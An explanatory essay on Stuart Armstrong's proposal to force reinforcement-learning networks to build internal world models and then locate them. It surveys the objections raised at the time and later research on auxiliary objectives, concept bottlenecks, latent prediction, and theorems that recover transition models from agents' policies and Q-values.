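# Forcing neural networks to use world models and finding those models inside them

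## What did Armstrong propose, and why?

Stuart Armstrong was a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In September 2021, his *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* proposed training a game-playing neural network so that it has to build an internal model of its world, and then looking for that model among its neurons. He wanted this to be practice for the harder task of reading the mental models in which he believed human values partly reside.

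### Background

Game-playing networks of this kind usually learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, such as points scored) and enters a new state. Training repeats this many times, adjusting the agent to collect more reward. The agent's resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

Some training methods work on the policy directly, making actions more likely when good rewards followed them. Others teach the agent Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, starts with guesses and corrects them after every step:

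Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The update needs s′, but the agent observes s′ after acting, so it never has to predict it. To play, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

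Both kinds of agent are model-free. They learn from reward to act or to estimate values, and they have no component built to predict the environment. A model-based agent has such a component and uses it to choose actions. The usual example is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games. *Uncovering brain wide planning strategies deep RL* (Garibbo, 2025) describes how it plans. MuZero grows a tree of possible continuations, and whenever it reaches the edge of the tree, its dynamics function simulates the outcome of one more action. Its prediction function then estimates how good the resulting state is, and MuZero uses that estimate to update the values along the branch. After a fixed number of simulations, it plays the move it has visited most often.

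In this literature, "world model" can mean either a state model or a transition model, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. A state model is an internal representation of how things are now, such as the position of every piece on a board. A transition model is an internal representation of what follows from each action. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, written P(next state | state, action). A network could have a perfect state model without having a transition model.

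To look for either, researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They train a probe, a simple function that reads a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a given square is empty. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. So researchers also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the supposed model predicts.

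### Why start with a game?

Armstrong starts from the premise that people have mental models of what might happen in the world and judge the outcomes in them as good or bad. If human values are defined within these models, an AI needs access to the models to learn those values.

Armstrong had reasons to distrust the easier method of watching what people do. He and Sören Mindermann had shown earlier that behaviour alone does not settle what an irrational agent wants. An agent that perfectly pursues some reward R takes exactly the same actions as one that does as badly as possible at pursuing the opposite reward, −R. Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the right one. Choosing between them requires information besides behaviour, and the inside of the agent's head is a natural place to look for it.

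Human brains are messy, so Armstrong suggested beginning with artificial agents, and with neural networks in particular because they superficially resemble us. Most deep reinforcement learning agents are model-free, so there may be no model in them to find. In model-based agents, the designers put the model in a separate component labelled "model", which leaves nothing to search for. Researchers who want to practise finding models need a network that has one in a place its designers did not choose, so Armstrong proposed forcing a network to form one.

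The post was the fourth of six in a sequence. Armstrong (2021), in *AI Safety Subprojects*, tied the sequence to two larger projects. One concerned model splintering, his name for what happens when the concepts behind an AI's goals stop fitting its situation. The other, which this proposal belonged to, was value learning, specifically learning the preferences of irrational agents. He wanted every subproject to make sense to ordinary machine learning researchers, to interest them for its own sake, and to have a solution that would extend to the big problems of AI safety. A toy game with a hidden model in it fits the first two requirements well. Whether it fits the third depends on how much a game-playing network has in common with a person, a point one commenter raised.

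### Forcing the model

Armstrong sketched several ways to make a network build a model. In the first, the network plays a game and also answers questions about features that the researchers have picked in advance, such as how many spaceships are on the screen. The questions are an auxiliary objective, an extra training goal added to the main one to shape what the network represents. A strong penalty on complexity goes on top. Armstrong gave no formula, but the ordinary way to write such a scheme is

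total loss = game loss + λ · question loss + μ · complexity,

where training tries to make the total small, and λ and μ set how much the questions and the penalty weigh against playing well.

The complexity penalty is the important part because without it the network could develop two unconnected circuits, one that counts spaceships to answer questions and one that plays the game. The penalty is larger for two circuits than for one, so Armstrong hoped that the network would come to play using the same categories it uses to answer. He wrote only that this "may" happen, and he was right to be cautious, because sharing features reduces complexity only if they also help with playing. If good play does not depend on the number of spaceships, the simplest network still has a small, separate circuit for counting them.

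His second scheme is more direct. The network sees the game but does not play it. Instead, it passes advice to another player, which can react only in terms of features the researchers have specified. All information must pass through this bottleneck before it can affect the action. Armstrong compared the scheme to an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The difference is that the researchers choose what the bottleneck represents, while an autoencoder learns this in training.

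The bottleneck closes the loophole in the question-answering scheme, because the system can no longer represent a feature in one place and choose its action by a separate route. But it opens another, because two players that learn together can turn the channel into a private code in which "three spaceships" means "go left", whatever is on the screen. To prevent that, the researchers would have to fix the second player's behaviour beforehand or penalise false reports.

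Both schemes require people to choose the features. Armstrong would have preferred a method that leaves the model unspecified, and he thought some approaches to transfer learning, in which a network applies what it learned on one task to another, might provide it. A reflex that suits one game tends to fail in a variant, while knowledge of how the objects move may still apply. He also suggested that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and other transformer networks might already contain something that could be called an internal model, without anyone having forced them to. Later experiments have tested ideas related to several of these.

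### Finding it

Armstrong wanted to search for the world model with something like OpenAI Microscope, a tool that shows what each neuron in an image classifier reacts to. He hoped to learn where the model is in the agent, how the network encodes it, and how the rest of the network accesses it. The researchers would then change the agent's architecture and search again to see whether their findings were general or specific to one design.

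Neuron visualisation is better suited to finding a state model than a transition model. A picture of what excites a neuron can reveal that it responds to spaceships, which is part of a state model. But a transition model relates the current state and an action to the next state, and no single picture of a preferred input shows that relation. A picture also doesn't establish that the neuron affects the agent's choices. Probes and interventions go further on both problems, but the post doesn't mention them.

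Armstrong wanted to see how feasible it is to force a reinforcement learning agent to construct mental models, and how easily one can identify them. He also wanted to know whether the models are spread out or tightly localised, stable or not, and reserved for one purpose or reused for others. Finally, he wanted to see whether the answers would lead to further research or apply directly to interactions between AI and people. He named no particular game, network or measure of success.

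### The objections

The post drew only a handful of comments, but they covered most of its weak points. Sergei Volodin predicted that agents which learn only a policy do not have good models of their environments, because solving an environment is simpler than understanding it. His example was CartPole, a standard beginner's task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on it upright. Roughly, the agent only has to go left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right. The same rule works for a range of masses, so nobody could recover the mass of the cart or the pole from the policy. A transition model would need those masses, since they affect how far the pole tips after a push.

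This argument is convincing for CartPole. It also supports the proposal, since there would be no need to force models on agents that acquired good ones anyway. But while reflexes are enough for CartPole, they may not be enough for harder games. They may also not be enough for a goal-conditioned agent, which is given a goal as input and can pursue many different goals. An agent that must move the cart to any requested spot while keeping the pole upright has more use for knowing how the cart responds to a push.

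Volodin had already tried the simplicity idea in a master's thesis at EPFL in Lausanne. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) looked for ways to turn an agent's raw observations into a few underlying features such that the causal model linking them has as few connections as possible. The comment reported that the resulting models were quite interpretable, but that the approach had worked only in small grid worlds and toy benchmarks. It also reported that the simplicity requirement makes the search for the causal graph NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. These results are encouraging for the idea that simplicity yields readable models, but they also suggest that such models are hard to compute. They bear only indirectly on Armstrong's scheme, because Volodin set out to learn an explicit model rather than find a hidden one.

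Another commenter objected to the spaceship example, arguing that a model is fundamentally about predicting the future and that a network that can count the ships currently on the screen may be only a pattern recogniser. In the terms above, Armstrong's questions test for a state model, but he needs a transition model. This is the most serious gap in the post, and asking about the next screen as well as the current one would partly close it.

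The commenter also suggested a remedy. If one part of the network detects the number of spaceships, researchers could search for another node whose current activation correlates with the detector's later output. The commenter thought that finding one would be strong evidence that the network simulates the future. The evidence would be weaker than that, because spaceship counts change slowly, so a node that only registers the present count will also correlate with the count a moment later. A real test has to check that the node predicts the later count better than the present count alone does, and that its prediction changes with the agent's action.

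The same idea could be used to force a network to form a model, by leaving half of it to recognise patterns and training the other half to predict what the first half will show next. Armstrong replied that he might use it. This method would be more likely to produce a transition model than questions about the present screen would, but it would also bring back the component labelled "model" that he had been trying to avoid.

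A further objection concerned the analogy with people. One commenter argued that the human brain is built with an explicit model, whose contents are learned, but that whether a given synapse belongs to the model should have a yes-or-no answer. If so, a MuZero clone resembles a person more closely than a model-free agent does, and searching for hidden models is practice for the wrong task. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related picture from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, in which a learning subsystem, made up mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, develops a model of the world. In this picture, the same subsystem also generates plans and predicts how well they will work, so researchers who located it would still have a lot of work to do to separate out the world model.

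Armstrong doubted that the yes-or-no answer exists, at least before someone has thought about what counts as a model "within the mess of human reasoning". The commenter had also pointed out that we probably won't be able to scan a living brain the way we can read a network's weights and activations. Armstrong hoped we would know what to look for by the time such scanners exist.

Armstrong explained what he was after most clearly when a commenter pressed him to define "model". The commenter was inclined to count learning that Brussels is the capital of Belgium, finding out that one likes a new soup, and learning to ride a bicycle all as changes to a mental model. Armstrong's definition was narrower. He said that vertigo, lust, pain reactions and some fear responses involve no model. Looking out at the cold and shivering doesn't involve one either, but working out how to respond to the cold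 does. People can even drive to work without any conscious modelling. "Anything that's more Q-learning is not model based," he concluded. A 2026 result about Q-values bears directly on this distinction.

This definition is a problem for Armstrong's first scheme, since a network can report the number of spaceships and still play by reflex. It also makes "partly" an important qualification in the claim that values reside partly in mental models, because lust and pain have a good deal to do with what people want, and by his account a search for models would miss them.

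Volodin's remaining worry was that the research might speed up AI capabilities. A world model lets an agent plan, and a good one helps it generalise. The right way of building models might also let agents learn from less experience, because the environments people care about share features such as distinct, lasting objects and places one can map. Armstrong thanked Volodin but did not address this point. The worry applies mainly to the proposal to force networks to use world models, since finding a model that a network already has does not improve its planning.

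### What became of the project

Armstrong seems never to have published a result from this subproject, and nobody else seems to have published one in its name. By September 2022, when he appeared on episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he had co-founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman and was working there on concept extrapolation, which grew out of the model-splintering part of his plans. His later remarks on the Alignment Forum, collected in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, deal largely with that work, which involves having an AI generate several ways of extending its reward data to new situations and then selecting among them. He reports no attempt there to force a model into a game-playing agent. The evidence on whether this can be done comes from other researchers, most of whom worked without reference to his post.

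## Can training force a network to build a model?

Researchers can get a network to build a model only indirectly, by changing its training objective, its inputs, or what information can pass between its parts, so that building a model becomes the easiest way to do well. Whether this works depends on what other strategies the network could learn.

### Questions and a simplicity penalty

In Armstrong's first scheme, the network is trained both to play a game and to answer questions about it, with a penalty of μ for each unit of complexity. An invented example shows when this works. Suppose that answering the questions takes 10 units of complexity, and that playing from the features used in those answers takes 3 more, for a total of 13. If the network instead played using a separate shortcut from pixels to actions that took 6 units, it would still need the 10 for answering questions, for a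 total of 16. If both versions play equally well, training favours the shared features. But if the shortcut takes only 2 units, the total is 12, and the simplest network uses one circuit to answer and another to play.

The 10 units don't affect the comparison, because both totals include them. A larger μ doesn't help either, since it multiplies both totals, and it can do harm. Suppose the 2-unit shortcut plays slightly worse, which adds 0.5 to the play loss. With μ = 0.1, the extra complexity of sharing adds only 0.1, so sharing has the lower total loss. With μ = 1, it adds 1, and the shortcut has the lower total loss. Armstrong asked for a strong simplicity penalty, but that favours reflexes wherever they are simple. It seems better to raise the shortcut's total loss by making the game more varied, which fits with a theorem that broad competence requires a model.

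Whether an agent's memory records the objects around it can depend on how the agent is trained. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) rewarded agents for visiting the objects in a simulated room. A separate decoder learned to answer questions such as "What shape is the red object?" from the agent's memory at the end of each episode. At first, the loss on these questions trained only the decoder, so it could use only information the agent already stored. The agent explored well, but the decoder answered only 4% of the shape questions correctly, no better than a decoder attached to an agent that saw nothing. When the question loss also trained the agent, accuracy rose to 96%.

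So training on questions can give an agent a state model that reward alone does not. But the ordinary agent explored well without knowing any shapes, as with the 2-unit shortcut, and the experiment gives no evidence that the question-trained agent used shapes to explore. Counting, the skill in Armstrong's spaceship example, was also much harder to teach. When asked how many objects of a given shape were in the room, the question-trained agent was right only 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the agent that saw nothing.

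*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) came closer to showing that an agent acts on what it has learned to report. Its agents had to pick the odd one out among several objects. In one experiment, the correct object during training differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any of the three earned the same reward. Some agents also learned to produce explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In the test that followed, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Those that had learned to mention a particular feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

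The earlier example would lead us to expect this result. A colour reflex is simple, but an agent that already represents shape for its explanations needs to learn little more to act on shape. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a training target. The result concerns features of the current scene, so it is evidence for a shared state model, not a transition model. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't force an agent to use the explanations directly.

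*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 60 grid-world tasks to fill in a short description of their situation: their position, the goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action helped, and what they were carrying. These agents did better than otherwise identical ones without this training on all the medium-difficulty tasks and on 40% of the hard ones. The descriptions made no difference on the easy tasks, and neither kind of agent solved the remaining hard tasks or the hardest group.

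On a medium task that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, describing only the position and the last action worked well, while describing only the goal and subgoal barely helped. The descriptions also made facts such as whether the target was in view easier to read from the activations. But the researchers didn't intervene on those activations to test whether play depended on them. The better scores may partly reflect a richer training signal, which kept the network's internal representations from collapsing into a few dimensions.

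*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, on puzzles, navigation and object handling. The model earned a reward for writing out the current state, its reasoning and the predicted next state before acting. It scored 0.76 overall, compared with 0.67 when it could reason in any form and 0.28 when it acted without writing anything first. The comparison with 0.67 is more informative, because a model that writes nothing also has less room to compute. Adding a reward for accurate descriptions and predictions, along with a finer way of crediting each turn, raised the score to 0.82.

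But the model makes its prediction after reasoning about which action to take, and it has access to the image throughout. It could choose an action for other reasons and then correctly describe the outcome.

### A bottleneck of named features

Armstrong's second scheme prevents that by letting the network pass on advice only in terms of features the researchers have named. Concept bottleneck models, used in image classification, are similar. They first predict a list of concepts that people have chosen, then compute the answer from that list alone. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model might predict the wing colour and beak shape, then use them to identify the species. People can read the list, correct an entry and see whether the answer changes.

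The main weakness of such models is leakage, which means that the named features carry information beyond what their names suggest. Networks usually output a concept as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the second player can distinguish values 0.01 apart. Every value from 0.90 to 0.99 then means "yes, there is a spaceship", but the choice among them can also carry any of ten messages. Eight such features allow a hundred million (10⁸) combinations that all mean eight yeses. If the features could only be yes or no, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations in all.

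Rounding the reports therefore removes most of the room for hidden information. Researchers can also train the reporting network for accuracy alone and freeze it before the player starts to learn, so that the two cannot develop a private code. Freezing isn't enough without rounding, because an accurate report of 0.7 may mean that an asteroid hides half the ship, and a capable player can learn to infer the asteroid. Other designs add an open side channel for unnamed information, so that the named features no longer need to carry it. Unless the channel is very narrow, this largely defeats Armstrong's purpose, because the player can rely on the unnamed information instead of the named features.

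Strict bottlenecks also hurt performance when the list leaves out something the task requires. Lampinen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work that used language. One group found benefits from passing a system's information through verbal descriptions, but a later group did better by using descriptions only to shape the system's features.

### Withheld observations

Two years before Armstrong's post, *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) tried observational dropout, a method that needs no list of features. At each step, the agent sees the real environment only with some probability p. The rest of the time, a second network generates the observation from the agent's last action and the previous observation, which may itself be generated. The policy's input doesn't indicate which kind of observation it contains. Reward from the real environment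 trains both networks, and no part of the training compares the generated observations with the real ones.

The main test was a harder version of CartPole in which the agent must swing the pole up before balancing it. Agents still solved the task when they saw a tenth of the frames, and about half the time when they saw a twentieth. To find out what the second network had learned, the researchers trained new policies entirely in the world it generated, then tested them in the real environment. When the original agent had seen around 3–5% of frames, some of these policies could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. When the agent saw frames more often, it could manage without a model and didn't learn one.

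Even the useful models were wrong in places, because training made their transition models only as accurate as the task required. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant. An agent that is already balancing the pole can wait for its next real observation, so accuracy there barely helps it, while swinging the pole up requires a better model of how the pole moves.

Freeman and colleagues also give an example that supports Volodin's doubts about simple balancing. A controller designed for a pole with randomly invented physics can also balance the real pole, and this holds for a wide variety of invented physics.

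For Armstrong, a drawback of the method is that the model sits in a separate network, where nobody needs to search for it. The researchers also warn that a capable policy could use the invented observations to get information that people can't interpret. They mostly kept their policies small to prevent this, and they report one grid-world model where it happened.

### Predicting the next internal state

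Training a network to predict its future observations is an old idea, and what the network learns depends on the details of the prediction task. In the room experiment, Das and colleagues also trained one agent to predict future frames in pixels. The decoder then answered 72% of the shape questions correctly, although the agent had never been trained on the questions. They trained another agent only to distinguish real future observations from ones taken from other episodes. It explored just as well, but the decoder answered 6% of the shape questions correctly.

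The commenter who wanted half of Armstrong's network to predict the other half proposed a different target, the network's own activations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method for transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, game moves or turns on a street map, and predicts the next one. At each position t it produces a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Because the transformer can look back at every earlier token, training puts little pressure on hₜ to summarize the past well.

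Next-Latent Prediction supplies one. During training, a small extra network receives hₜ and the token that actually came next, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. The loss is

total loss = next-token loss + λ₁ · state error + λ₂ · token error

The state error is the distance between the predicted and actual hₜ₊₁. The token error measures how much the token probabilities computed from these two states differ.

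Training could make the hidden states easy to predict by making them all alike. A stop-gradient guards against this by treating the actual hₜ₊₁ as fixed when training reduces the error. Training can then improve the predictor or put more useful information into hₜ, but it cannot move the target towards the prediction. The next-token loss already works against this collapse, since identical states would give identical next-token predictions, but the researchers got better results with the stop-gradient.

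If training succeeds perfectly, each hidden state is a belief state, a summary of the past that suffices for predicting the future:

P(future tokens | hₜ) = P(future tokens | all tokens up to t)

The proof starts from the fact that the network can compute the next token's probabilities from hₜ. For each possible next token, the predictor gives hₜ₊₁, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. No step uses the earlier tokens, so hₜ must already contain everything about them that is needed to predict the rest of the sequence. Ordinary next-token training guarantees only the first step, that the next token's probabilities can be computed from hₜ.

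However, the theorem doesn't imply that the summary is short, since a hidden state that stored the entire past would also count as a summary. Compactness has to come from the limited size of the state and the simplicity of the predictor, and only experiments can show how compact the summary is.

Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true model is the street map. They compared their method with ordinary next-token training and with training to predict several tokens ahead.

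| Measure | Next token only | Several tokens ahead | Next-Latent Prediction | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns on familiar kinds of trip | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes for new pairs of endpoints | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Same continuation after reaching the same crossing by different routes | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
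| Effective number of dimensions in the hidden states | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 | – |

The same-crossing score is the most direct test of a state model, because a taxi's options depend on where it is and where it is going, not on how it got there. Next-Latent Prediction scored highest, but in 29% of cases the network still continued differently depending on the route it had taken. On detours, it only tied with multi-token training, so some of the benefit may come from any training to predict further ahead.

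The method helped more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy was 33.1% with ordinary training, 39.2% when the network predicted one extra token, and 54.8% when it predicted one hidden state ahead. At eight steps ahead, the two kinds of prediction performed almost equally well, with 58.7% for hidden states and 57.3% for tokens.

In general language modelling the gains are small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.82% to 59.21%. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used the method in much smaller models trained on 10 million words and found a significant benefit, though the choice of architecture mattered more for grammar.

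None of these networks learned from reward, so they test Armstrong's idea only by analogy. But the method avoids one of his difficulties. The extra network is a labelled transition model, and the researchers can discard it after training. This leaves an ordinary transformer whose hidden states should contain a state model, in a form the researchers did not choose.

### Kepler, Newton and a shorter memory

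Planetary orbits make a good test case because there are two well-known ways to predict them. Kepler described the shape of an orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton gave a rule for how the sun's pull changes a planet's motion from moment to moment. You can use either to predict where the planet goes next, but only Newton's account includes the force.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces it produced were poor, although a network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should have been able to compute them easily.

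The researchers also searched for a formula to summarise the forces the model predicted. They got a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. This formula leaves out the distance to the sun. When they ran the search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

That comparison is somewhat generous. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects the planet's path, so a network that sees only paths has little information from which to estimate it. But this doesn't explain why the formula kept changing.

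Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with its own randomly initialised vector. At first, the vectors of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins, so the network had to learn the layout of space from data. It did so only roughly. A linear probe on the token vectors recovered positions with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could not accurately compute the distances that the law of gravitation depends on.

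Fewer bins helped. In a simpler one-dimensional setting, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned layout followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, but it causes another one. Small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this.

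Even then, the network didn't learn a Newtonian model when it could see the last 100 positions. Probes recovered the properties of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, at about 0.9. When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

A standard approximation shows why two positions should have this effect:

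next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · (time step)²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it continued straight at its present speed. The network then only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, the network can fit the whole curve and extend it instead of working out the acceleration.

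I find the probe results less conclusive than the reversal makes them look

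## Does an agent trained only to act end up with a model anyway?

Giving an agent many different goals may be enough to make it build a model that nobody specified, as Armstrong would have preferred. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy encodes a transition model, however it was trained. Researchers can recover this model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first, without looking inside it.

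### What the theorem requires

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities stay the same over time and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is goal-conditioned, always sees the current state, and never randomises.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also offer a choice of sequences, in which case completing any one of them counts as success. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal with up to n sub-goals it must satisfy

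P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is its maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Now let P be the true probability of some next state, given a state and an action. The agent's policy alone is enough to compute an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

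For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to √(0.5/9) ≈ 0.24 when n = 11, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. When n = 101, the error is at most √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.075, which narrows the range to between 0.43 and 0.57. Longer goals can also make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but if it does so on goals with 901 sub-goals, the error is again at most about 0.075.

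Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly argues that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that determine whether they succeed.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose researchers want to know the probability P that a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. They give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or step right and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. There is no time limit, so the agent can always get back to the door for another push. The agent's first step commits it to one of the two options, and its chance of success then depends only on how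 often the door opens.

If P is 0.3, the door opens at most twice in ten pushes with probability 0.38, and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The researchers raise k until the agent switches, and a switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 also has to switch at 3, because switching one step earlier or later would be a much worse bet. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. More pushes give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

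Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length the agent could handle with an average failure rate of about 0.04.

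For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.032 as the goals used in the procedure grew from 10 sub-goals to 100, then barely changed up to 600. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, in which case further questions could not remove it.

But these agents were model-based, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model-free agent acquires a model. It is still a fair test of whether an agent's choices reveal one, because the procedure had access only to the agents' policies.

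### Immediate goals and reflexes

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model. If an agent only has to reach the right state in the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that the size of a transition probability can't be inferred from the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind. Their argument uses an environment where every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probabilities.

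This supports the intuition behind the CartPole objection, that an agent can solve a simple task without a model, but doesn't quite prove it. Keeping a pole upright is a single goal that lasts for many steps, so neither result covers it. The theorem that guarantees a model requires goals that are varied as well as long, because the agent must choose well between many pairs of alternatives, and an agent that only balances a pole never faces those choices.

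### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise. The extended theorem requires δ to be below 0.5, because otherwise the agent could flip a coin between the two bets and succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, with a maximum error of about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101.

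For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes showed that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one success and several failures in a row. If the sticky door opens with probability P = 0.3 on each push, opening on one push is less likely than staying shut for three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) but more likely than staying shut for four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). From a perfect agent's choices, we can therefore infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

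The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same. This works because the goals have no time limit, so after its first step the agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times. It only has to know which number of openings is more likely. And since the goals refer to the true states, the agent can achieve one without being able to tell.

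Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to an agent, it can then be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. This makes the extension less useful than it sounds, since people often judge an agent by results that both they and the agent can observe.

### From Q-values to a transition model

An agent's policy shows only which action it prefers, while its Q-values also show by how much. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses Q-values to recover transition models from model-free agents. The main obstacle, called value equivalence, is that different transition models can produce exactly the same Q-values. In a maze with one goal, for example, a cell's value may depend only on its distance from the goal. If two cells are equally far away, the Q-value of a move doesn't show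 which of them the move leads to.

Additional goals can settle the matter. Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with true probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The agent has three goals, and each values arriving in its own state at 0.9 and in either of the others at 0.5. These values already include rewards and discounting. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the Q-value of the action for the first goal is

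Q₁ = 0.9p₁ + 0.5p₂ + 0.5p₃ = 0.5 + 0.4p₁

The agent's Q-value for the first goal is 0.58, so p₁ = 0.2. The other two states have the same value under that goal, so p₂ and p₃ could be 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.7. The second goal's Q-value of 0.70 gives p₂ = 0.5, and the third goal's Q-value of 0.62 gives p₃ = 0.3.

Real Q-values contain errors, and their effect depends on the goals. In this example, an error of 0.02 in a Q-value shifts the probability by 0.05. If the value of each goal's own state were 0.52 instead of 0.9, the same error would shift the probability by 1, making the estimate useless.

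In general, an environment with S states needs S goals, and Letcher and colleagues proved that almost any choice of rewards then works. Fewer goals are enough when researchers know which outcomes are possible. In the example, they could skip the third goal and calculate p₃ from the other two probabilities, since all three sum to 1. If an action taken from a given state always leads to the same next state, one goal is enough as long as it gives every state a different value, because the action's Q-value then matches only one possible next state.

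The researchers' method, P-learning, reverses Q-learning. It keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the model fits them. If the goals don't fully determine the model, the result depends partly on the initial guess.

### Four rooms and a robot arm

Letcher and colleagues tested the idea in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided by walls. They recovered a transition model and trained new policies entirely inside it, on tasks the original agent had never been given. They then tested those policies in the real environment.

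| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Score on new tasks | Extra help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal | Random noise in the rewards, so that no two cells had the same value |
| Windy | Goes in the chosen direction half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal | Only neighbouring cells allowed as outcomes |
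| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal | None |

The general guarantee would have required 68 goals for the teleporting version.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent had only four goals, each a position for the arm's fingertip. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with an error of 0.57 on a normalised scale, but the recovered transition model had an error of only 0.00012. This is possibly because P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate to each other, and small mistakes in those relations can add up to large errors in the Q-values.

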